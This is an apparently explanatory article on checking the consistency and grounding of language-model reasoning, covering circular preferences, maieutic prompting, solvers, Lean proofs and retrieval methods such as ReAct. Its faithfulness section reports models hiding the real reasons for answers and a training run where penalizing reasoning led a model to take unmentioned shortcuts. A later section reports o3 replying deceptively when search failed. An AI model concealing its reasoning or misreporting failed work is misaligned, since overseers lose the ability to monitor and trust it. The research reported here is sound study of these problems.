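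The models had more trouble when they had to combine many relations. In another test, the prompt described an invented map, so the researchers could count outright errors. R1 made none when the prompt gave each place's position relative to one central place. When the prompt gave each position relative to the previous place, R1 got about 26% of the relations wrong and GPT-4o about 72%, while o4-mini's error rate was at most about 3%.

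Loops also appear when a model judges which of two things is better or more urgent. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measure them with a statistic that dates back decades. A circular triad is a set of three items in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the judge compares every pair among n items, and item i wins sᵢ of its comparisons, the number of circular triads is

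T = C(n, 3) − Σ C(sᵢ, 2),

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from n. The coefficient of consistency is

ζ = 1 − T / T_max,

where T_max is n(n² − 1)/24 for odd n and n(n² − 4)/24 for even n. Suppose five patients win 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. There are 10 possible triads, and the sum is 6 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 9, so T is 1. T_max is 5, which gives ζ = 0.8. With 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, there would be no loops and ζ would be 1.

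Counting loops should not be the only check. A judge that picked a random ranking for each run and applied it consistently would have no loops, but its rankings from different runs would be unrelated. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also compare rankings from separate runs. They had three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters rank households for housing and patients for emergency care. Llama had the fewest loops on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings were the most similar from run to run, even though it had the most loops on three of the datasets.

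Larger models also produce circular preferences. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), models compared long answers to the same question, and the rate of circular preferences was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A controller that uses such comparisons to prune a tree may keep a different branch depending on which two it compares first. Repeating each comparison may not solve this. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that random noise around a single ranking could not explain the inconsistent preferences of any model it tested.

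### Whether the conclusion follows from the steps

*Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) begins by testing whether a model can predict its own behaviour. Each model continued a passage, then had to pick out its own continuation from five options. On Wikipedia text, the largest GPT-3 model chose correctly 26 to 31% of the time, where guessing gives 20%, and the smaller ones did no better than chance. GPT-4 reached 59.9% on everyday conversation when the continuations were six words long.

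They also tested whether a model gave the same answer after they replaced part of a problem with the model's own answer to that part. If a model answers 6 when asked for 2 × 3, it should give the same answer to (2 × 3) + (6 / 2) as to 6 + (6 / 2). On harder arithmetic problems, with numbers up to 999, both GPT-4 and the largest GPT-3 model were consistent less than half the time. In 90% of the inconsistent cases, the model got the replaced part right but then gave two different final answers.

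Those models had to answer immediately. A current model usually writes the 6 down before using it, so the more useful test is whether its conclusion matches its written steps:

1. Remove the final answer from the reply.
2. Paste the question and the remaining steps into a new conversation, and ask what the steps imply.
3. Compare the result with the answer removed in step 1.

A mismatch counts as an inconsistency even if the original answer was right. If the last step is a calculation, a program can make the comparison more reliably than a model. Rao and colleagues used both kinds of check in their truth-table experiment.

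### Maieutic prompting: keeping the claims that fit together

Finding a contradiction doesn't show which claim to give up. Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, let a solver decide. The name refers to Socrates' method of questioning people until their beliefs conflict. Their method determines whether a statement is true or false:

1. The model writes several explanations of why the statement is true and several of why it is false.
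2. The controller asks the model about each explanation and its negation. If the model accepts one and rejects the other, the explanation passes.
3. If an explanation fails, the model writes reasons for and against it, which the controller tests in the same way. The controller removes branches that never reach a claim that passes.
4. Each claim at the end of a branch gets a weight that reflects how strongly the model believes it. A small separate model labels which claims support or contradict each other.
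5. A solver marks every claim true or false so that the total weight of the satisfied conditions is as high as possible. This problem is called weighted MAX-SAT.

The weight of a claim E is

w = (p(true | E) − p(true | not E)) / (p(true | E) + p(true | not E)),

where p(true | E) is the probability that the model answers "true" when asked about E. If the model gives 0.95 to "penguins are birds" and 0.05 to its negation, the weight is 0.9.

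Suppose the model also gives "all birds fly" a weight of 0.6 and "penguins do not fly" a weight of 0.8. The three claims can't all be true, so the solver has to reject at least one:

| Claim rejected | Weight lost | Weight kept | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins are birds | 0.9 | 1.4 | Penguins are not birds |
| All birds fly | 0.6 | 1.7 | Some birds do not fly |
| Penguins do not fly | 0.8 | 1.5 | Penguins fly |

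Rejecting "all birds fly" gives up the least weight, and that claim happens to be the false one. But if the model had given it a weight of 0.95, the solver would give up the least by rejecting "penguins do not fly". It would then keep a total weight of 1.85 and conclude that penguins fly. Both results are free of contradictions, and the weights determine which one the solver reaches. The weights come from the same memory that produced the claims.

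The example also shows how a contradiction can go unnoticed, because the claims conflict only when all three are taken together. The small model that Jung and colleagues used labels claims in pairs, so it could miss a conflict like this unless it had already learned something about penguins.

They tested the method with a 2022 version of GPT-3 on three sets of true-or-false statements. On Com2Sense, a set of commonsense statements, the method scored 72.5%, while a vote over 20 chains scored 61.4%, even though the tree never had more than 18 explanations. A tree with only one level scored 61.3%, so the gain depended on testing the explanations further. Replacing the small model's labels with the language model's own probabilities lowered the score to 65.6%.

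Com2Sense also measures consistency directly, because it pairs each statement with a similar one that has the opposite answer. Maieutic prompting got 75.0% of the test statements right, and both statements in a pair right 68.7% of the time. For UnifiedQA-3B, a model trained on the task, these figures were 71.3% and 51.3%. The smaller gap between the two figures for maieutic prompting suggests that it made answers more consistent, though Jung and colleagues give no paired scores for chains or voting on this dataset.

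People also rated the explanations that the solver had accepted. Among the questions the method got wrong, all the accepted explanations were factual in 42% of cases. In the other 58%, at least one was not fully factual, as in the second penguin example. Some of the questions had no clear right answer, so not all the "wrong" answers were real mistakes.

### Self-Graph Reasoning and its missing consistency test

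Several research groups have suggested that writing reasoning as a graph would itself prevent contradictions, because each step has to name the steps it came from. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this claim for Self-Graph Reasoning in *From Chains to Graphs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B to write a list of links, each stating that one step "leads to" another, and then an answer.

GPT-4o wrote the training graphs. For each question, it produced three graphs and merged them into one, which the researchers kept if it ended in the right answer. This left 9,869 examples. But the prompts already contained the right answer, so GPT-4o was justifying an answer it had been given.

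| Test | Questions | Base model | With graph training | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic) | 1,572 | 64.0% | 69.9% | 85.8% |
| AIW (family puzzles) | 200 | 19.5% | 57.5% | 76.0% |
| AR-LSAT (law school logic games) | 230 | 31.3% | 31.7% | 96.2% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 1,273 | 63.6% | 78.8% | – |
| MathQA (maths) | 2,985 | 38.1% | 67.2% | 73.1% |
| Average | | 43.3% | 61.0% | – |

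The average rose by 17.7 points. The largest gain was on AIW, which has questions such as how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has four brothers and three sisters. (The answer is four, because Alice is also his sister.) On AR-LSAT, the gain was one question out of 230, even though a method that improves consistency should help most with questions like these, which give a set of rules that must all hold at once.

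Some of the other gains may come from writing any steps at all. The researchers prompted the base model only for an answer but told the graph-trained model to think step by step. They never tested the same Llama model with an ordinary chain. Chains raised two other models' AIW scores by only 1.7 and 5.5 points, so a chain may not account for all of the Llama model's gain on that test. But Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model with no graph training, scored 80.4% on LogiQA and 80.0% on AIW. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest it may have seen those tests during training.

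Graph training did not help a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose average score went from 33.2% to 32.9%. Further training that rewarded right answers raised the score to 36.5%, but the written reasoning got worse because the model sometimes left out intermediate steps.

All of these scores measure accuracy. The paper reports that the method "consistently improves reasoning consistency" but never counts contradictions, compares the answer with what the graph implies, or rewords a question to see whether the answer changes. The method also doesn't check the links between steps, so the model can write that one step leads to another when it doesn't. A direct test would apply the three-step check above to the graphs and to ordinary chains from the same model. Until someone runs that test, the claim that graphs fix inconsistency has little support.

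### Whether the written steps are the real reasons

A model's written steps can agree with its answer even when it reached the answer some other way. Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what actually led to the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested faithfulness by adding a bias to the prompt. In one version, the right answer to every worked example was option A. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. These changes lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, yet the models' explanations almost never mentioned the bias and instead gave plausible reasons for the wrong answer.

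Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the same idea to reasoning models. The researchers put hints in the prompts and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

The problem also appears without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and collected ten replies to each question. Answering "yes" to both or "no" to both is a contradiction. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered "no" to the reverse question, on the grounds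 that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In other pairs, models changed the facts, for example by giving a film two different release dates.

The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was much less accurate on one version and the errors matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a reasoning limit of 1,024 tokens. Raising that limit to 64,000 tokens made Claude slightly less faithful, because it made up reasons for answers it had previously declined to give. These rates exclude occasional contradictions, so the total is higher. Different wordings may also lead a model to retrieve different information, but tests of the models' internal activity suggested that the bias was partly present before the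 reasoning began.

In another test, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut off each chain after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. If the answer stops changing early on, the later steps probably didn't affect it. This doesn't prove that those steps are false or misleading, since a person can also settle on an answer first and then explain it correctly.

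Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from grading, the rate of mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that penalizing the reasoning caused the omissions. Rewarding a graph for looking consistent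 could similarly produce tidier steps without changing how the model reaches its answer.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI's researchers expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. Better base models can solve more problems without writing any steps, and reinforcement learning can give a model more control over what its steps contain. They describe both abilities as imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model.

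### Handing the inference to a solver

A step can justify an answer even if the model didn't use it to find the answer, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on how it was produced. *Logic-LM* (2023) relies on this by having a language model translate a problem into formulas and a solver work out what follows from them. If the solver can't read a formula, the model uses the error message to correct it. Across five logic datasets, the method raised accuracy by an average of 18.4% over chain-of-thought prompting.

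*VeriCoT* (2025) applies a solver to the chain itself. A model translates each step into a formula and identifies the premises the step depends on, which can come from a source text, common knowledge or earlier steps. The solver then tests whether the step follows from those premises. A failed test can show that a step contradicts an earlier one or needs an unstated premise.

The solver's inferences are reliable, but the translation may not be. "Birds fly" could become

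for every x, if x is a bird, then x flies.

This formula contradicts the statements "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" combined. But people who say that birds fly usually allow for exceptions, so the translation created the conflict.

Translation errors can also go unnoticed. Suppose a model translates the museum's family ticket as covering two adults and all their children. A solver will then prove that two adults and three children pay £30, although the real price is £35. The proof follows from the formula, and the solver returns no error message because the formula is well formed. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the formula with the original sentence.

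### Proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and whether or not the written reasoning behind it was faithful.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He found the proof with the company's model, Claude, in the form of 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to check by hand. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude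 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that further computer checks by an outside mathematician also confirmed the result.

People still have to check what the proof proves. The Riemann hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from a known set of "trivial" ones, has a real part of exactly 1/2. Anyone who relies on a Lean proof of it needs to check that the Lean statement expresses this, that its definitions are the standard ones, and that the proof adds no assumptions. This takes much less work than reading the whole proof, and it is possible because mathematicians already agree on exact definitions.

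Most everyday questions have no such definitions. A contract may depend on what counts as "reasonable notice", and two careful people could translate that phrase into different formulas. A proof also has to take facts about the world as assumptions, which the kernel can't check. If someone enters the false assumption "Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature", Lean will accept a proof that a Japanese novelist won the prize that year.

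## Tying factual steps to outside sources

Neither a proof checker nor a longer chain of thought can supply a missing fact, so the evidence has to come from outside the model. Grounding a thought means looking up its claims and keeping the source with it.

### Looking up each factual step

The same procedure works for a chain, a tree or a graph:

1. Mark the thoughts that state a fact about the world. Plans don't need a source, and a program can check calculations.
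2. Search for each marked claim in documents or a database.
3. Attach the passage that bears on the claim, with its source and date.
4. Label the claim supported, contradicted or unsupported.
5. Correct or drop the claims that failed, and redo every later thought that depends on them.
6. Answer from what is left, or reply that the evidence is missing.

Suppose the question is which country the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature was born in, and the model starts from its usual mistake:

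| Thought | Depends on | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Haruki Murakami won the prize | – | The official list names Jon Fosse | Contradicted |
| 2. Murakami was born in Japan | 1 | A biography agrees | True, but no longer relevant |
| 3. The answer is Japan | 2 | – | Redo |

The controller replaces the first thought with "Jon Fosse won the prize". The model then looks up Fosse's birthplace and answers Norway. The second thought was true, so a system that checked each fact separately would have kept it. The controller drops it only because it has a record that the second thought depends on the first.

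The lookup also has to cover enough of the source. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, built an automatic checker that runs up to five rounds of searches per claim and opens full web pages and PDFs. It tests separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. On about 120 claims, its judgments of support matched those of human annotators 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for an older checker that reads only search-result snippets. Two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

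### ReAct: alternating thoughts and searches

An early method of this kind came from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, a year before Yao's tree of thoughts. The name is short for "reason and act". The model writes a thought and then an action, software carries out the action, and the result joins the context before the next thought. There are three actions:

- "search" returns the first five sentences of a named Wikipedia page, or five similar page names if that page doesn't exist;
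- "lookup" returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase;
- "finish" gives the answer.

The researchers tested it with PaLM 540B on HotpotQA and on FEVER, where the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. The prompt contained only the question or claim, so the model had to remember the facts or look them up.

| Method | HotpotQA, exact match | FEVER, accuracy |
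|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| One chain | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Vote over 21 chains | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Searching without written thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, then a vote if it finds no answer | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| A vote, then ReAct if the chains disagree | 34.2% | 64.6% |

ReAct beat a single chain on FEVER but lost to it on HotpotQA. To find out why, the researchers read 50 right and 50 wrong HotpotQA replies from each method. Among the right answers, 14% of the chains contained a made-up fact or step, compared with 6% of the ReAct replies. The wrong answers had these causes:

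| Cause of the wrong answer | Chain | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated facts or reasoning | 56% | 0% |
| Other reasoning errors | 16% | 47% |
| Search found nothing useful | – | 23% |
| Right answer, but worded differently from the key | 28% | 29% |

Combining these rates with the scores suggests that about 44% of all chain-of-thought replies contained a hallucination, compared with about 2% of ReAct's. The samples are small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

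Accuracy still fell because searching caused new failures. The model often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and it had trouble recovering from a useless search. The search tool was also deliberately weak. Scoring only final answers would have ranked ReAct below chain of thought on HotpotQA and hidden the drop in hallucination.

The two combined methods did best. One switched from ReAct to a vote after seven steps without an answer on HotpotQA, or five on FEVER. The other began with a vote and searched only if no answer got at least half the votes. This saves searches, but if most of the chains agreed on Murakami, the method would not look up the Nobel winner.

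How well ReAct prompting worked also depended on the model. With smaller versions of PaLM, it scored lowest of the four basic methods on HotpotQA. Training those models on 3,000 successful ReAct replies made it the best of the four. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's gains on planning tasks such as AlfWorld, a text-based game, to worked examples that closely resemble the test problem, and finds no benefit there from alternating thoughts and actions. This criticism concerns planning, so it doesn't undermine the count of hallucinations on HotpotQA.

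### Following a path through a graph of facts

Some methods search a knowledge graph instead of web pages. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Earth, orbits, Sun). It links things in the world, whereas a graph of thoughts links reasoning steps, which may all be false. A model can explore a knowledge graph using a single chain of thoughts.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, had a model search a knowledge graph while keeping the three most promising paths. Suppose the question is which party has a majority in the country whose capital is Canberra:

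1. The model picks Canberra as the starting point.
2. Software lists all the relations attached to Canberra, and the model keeps "capital of", "country" and "territory".
3. Software follows these to Australia and the Australian Capital Territory, and the model scores the results.
4. The model judges whether the paths are enough to answer the question. If not, the search goes one relation further, up to a limit of three.

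In this example the graph has no "majority party" relation, but it contains the triple (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese). The model supplies Albanese's party from memory, so the last fact in the answer has no source. If the search reaches its limit without finding enough, the model answers entirely from memory. A user therefore needs to see which facts came from the graph.

With three paths and three levels, the method can take up to 2 × 3 × 3 + 3 + 1 = 22 calls to the model. A simpler version takes at most 13 because it picks entities at random instead of having the model score them. On Complex WebQuestions, whose questions require following several relations, ChatGPT scored 38.8% with one chain, 45.4% with a vote over chains, and between 57% and 59% with the two versions of Think-on-Graph. On the easier WebQSP, it scored 62.2% with one chain and 76.2% with the full method.

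In *Reasoning on Graphs*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) had the model plan which relations to follow before looking anything up. For the question "Who is the brother of Justin Bieber?", the plan is "child of", then "has son". Software follows that path through a knowledge graph, and the model answers from the results after filtering out Bieber himself, who is also a son of his parents.

| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | WebQSP | Complex WebQuestions |
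|---|---|---|
| No graph | 64.4% | 34.6% |
| Retrieved paths added to the prompt | 74.2% | 56.4% |
| Full method, with a trained model | 85.7% | 62.6% |

The model in the full method had been trained on questions from both datasets and on the knowledge graph. The middle row better indicates what the evidence adds for an ordinary model, although a trained model still planned the paths.

The benefit depends on which paths are used. Luo and colleagues also measured F1, which penalises both missing and extra answers. On WebQSP, F1 was 70.8 with planned paths, 49.7 with no paths and 35.2 with random ones, so irrelevant evidence was worse than none. On Complex WebQuestions, random paths were slightly better than none (37.6 against 33.8).

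These results are close to the best case for knowledge graphs, because both datasets come with a matching graph, Freebase, and the researchers assumed it contained the answers. Many everyday questions have no such graph.

### Building the graph during the task

*Affordable AI Assistants with Knowledge Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Paleari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model builds a graph of facts as it works. In each round, the software samples several replies from the model and uses a vote to decide whether to gather more information or answer. To gather more, the model chooses a tool, such as a web browser or Python, and the software stores the results in the graph as triples. To answer, the model queries the graph, writes a script to search it, or reads the whole graph in its prompt.

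One task asks about a virtual-reality video narrated by the actor who voiced Gollum in *The Lord of the Rings*. The model's thought that Andy Serkis played Gollum becomes a triple, and a web search then finds videos Serkis narrated. The software stores the model's thoughts and its tools' results in the same form, so a fact in the graph may have no outside source. Recording where each triple came from would help anyone who needs grounded answers tell the two apart.

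The researchers tested the method with GPT-4o mini on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that require web pages, files and calculations. Its best single version solved nine more tasks than the main baseline, Hugging Face Agents, using the same model. Costs were 42 to 62% lower. The paper also reports a total of 71 solved tasks, more than twice the baseline's, but this includes every task that at least one of several versions solved. To get that result, a user would have to know which version was right on each task.

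Besta's method solved nearly twice as many tasks with a graph as without one. Other comparisons suggest that storing facts as a graph isn't enough by itself. Two simpler systems received the same information from the tools but couldn't gather more. The one that searched it as plain text solved 35 tasks, and the one that turned it into a fixed graph solved 23. In many of the tasks that Besta's method failed, the graph contained the required fact but the model's query didn't retrieve it.

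On a sample of 433 SimpleQA questions, Knowledge Graph of Thoughts got 73.2% right and Hugging Face Agents got 66.1%. If the results are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so the lead is probably not due to chance. Newer models have passed these scores with ordinary web search. Fan and colleagues cite 90% on SimpleQA for a search version of GPT-4o and 95.1% for GPT-5. On the same 165 GAIA tasks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) records 64.8% for an agent using Claude Opus 4, compared with 43% (71 tasks) for Knowledge Graph of Thoughts. The newer systems use stronger models, so the comparison doesn't show whether a graph would help them.

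### Whether the source or the structure brings the gain

Most of these experiments add sources and a new structure at the same time. Amayuelas, Sain and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, came closer to separating them by running chains, trees and graphs of thoughts over the same knowledge graphs. Their questions came from GRBench, a benchmark introduced in *Graph Chain-of-Thought* (2024). The model could find a node, read its text, list its neighbours or count them. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 70B on two subjects:

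| Method | Biology | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no source | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| One search for relevant text | 11.9 | 10.3 |
| One search, with neighbouring facts | 38.9 | 18.0 |
| Chain with a lookup at each step | 50.0 | 33.5 |
| Tree with lookups | 64.5 | 40.3 |
| Graph of thoughts with lookups | 65.6 | 40.7 |

The scores are Rouge-L, which measures how closely the wording of an answer matches the key, so they aren't hallucination rates.

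Moving from a direct answer to a chain with lookups added 38.5 points in biology and 23.7 in healthcare. Branching added another 14.5 and 6.8, and merging branches added about one point or less. Most of the gain therefore came from the lookups. A single text search barely helped, so the lookups have to return the right facts. The researchers found that the models had trouble combining facts from separate branches. The table shows trees and graphs in which the model selected the best branches. When it gave branches numerical scores instead, the graph's biology result fell to 56.6, below the tree's 64.4.

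Branching may also have helped partly by giving the model more evidence. The tree kept three branches, each with its own lookups, so it could read more of the knowledge graph and used more computation. The experiment didn't compare it with a vote over several grounded chains, which would have been a fairer baseline. It also didn't test a tree or graph without lookups, so we can't tell from it how much structure helps when the model has only its memory.

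The results fit a distinction in the survey *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which treats retrieval as a remedy for missing knowledge and reasoning methods as a remedy for faulty inference. ReAct showed the same pattern, since searching removed invented facts but left more reasoning errors.

Structure can also improve the search for sources. *Layer-of-Thoughts Prompting (LoT)* (Fungwacharakorn, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used a graph of thoughts to find articles of the Japanese Civil Code relevant to a bar exam question. The first layer filters the articles by keyword, the next applies increasingly specific conditions, and the last checks whether each remaining article helps answer the question. On average, 83.8% of the articles it returned were relevant, and it found 83.9% of the relevant ones. The method beat the best systems in a 2024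 competition on the task, but the test measured retrieval, not whether answers based on the articles were true.

### The same model with search on and off

Turning web search on and off for one model gives a cleaner measure of what sources add. OpenAI ran such tests for OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on long factual answers, using o3 with web access to extract and check each claim. The percentages of false claims below come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*:

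| Test | GPT-5 with thinking, off → on | o3, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% → 0.7% | 5.9% → 4.5% |
| LongFact, people, places and other objects | 1.4% → 0.8% | 7.9% → 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% → 1.0% | 24.2% → 5.7% |

Search lowered the rate in every case. It helped most with biographies, as the theory about arbitrary facts would predict, removing about three-quarters of the false claims from both models.

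Errors were more common in answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports errors in 4.5% of claims from GPT-5 with thinking and 12.7% from o3, both with search on. GPT-5 made at least one major false claim in 4.8% of its replies, and o3 did so in 22.0%. These figures are approximate because the automatic grader agreed with people on only 75% of claims.

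HalluHard gives much higher rates. Its 950 opening questions cover law, research, medicine and programming, and many are on obscure points. Another model then asks follow-up questions. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it. Errors became more common in later turns because the tested model built on its earlier mistakes.

Outside the programming questions, HalluHard also requires the model to cite a source for each factual claim. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. Without search, the model has to cite from memory, so some of the drop from 60% to 30% may come from better citations rather than more true claims.

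### How grounding fails

The search may return nothing useful, as it did in 23% of ReAct's failures. A model may then answer as if the search had worked. When OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors, o3 gave a deceptive reply 61% of the time and GPT-5 with thinking 11% of the time. A controller can guard against this by recording whether each lookup succeeded and treating a failed one as missing evidence.

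Sources can also disagree, or be right about different dates. Luo and colleagues give the example of a question about the home stadium of the 1946 World Series winners. ChatGPT answered Sportsman's Park, where the St. Louis Cardinals played that season. The researchers called this a hallucination because the answer key had Busch Stadium, the team's later home. The knowledge graph returned both Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium, with no dates. The question doesn't specify a year for the stadium, so either Sportsman's Park or Busch Stadium could be right, and more searching won't settle this until someone decides which date is meant. Yao and colleagues also found outdated answers in HotpotQA's key, which can penalise a method for finding current information.

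A citation can be real and still not support the claim. In one case from HalluHard, a model claimed that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA. That paper states that the answers should not change over time. Checking only that the link works would miss this error. Fan and colleagues found that such errors remained common in the leading models even with search on.

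Finally, the model may answer from memory even when it has the right document. Amayuelas and colleagues warn that their models can still add claims that aren't in the knowledge graph. A reader can test for this by changing a fact in a copy of the document, such as a date, and asking the question again. If the answer doesn't change, the model probably isn't using the document, and a citation to it is weak evidence of where the answer came from.
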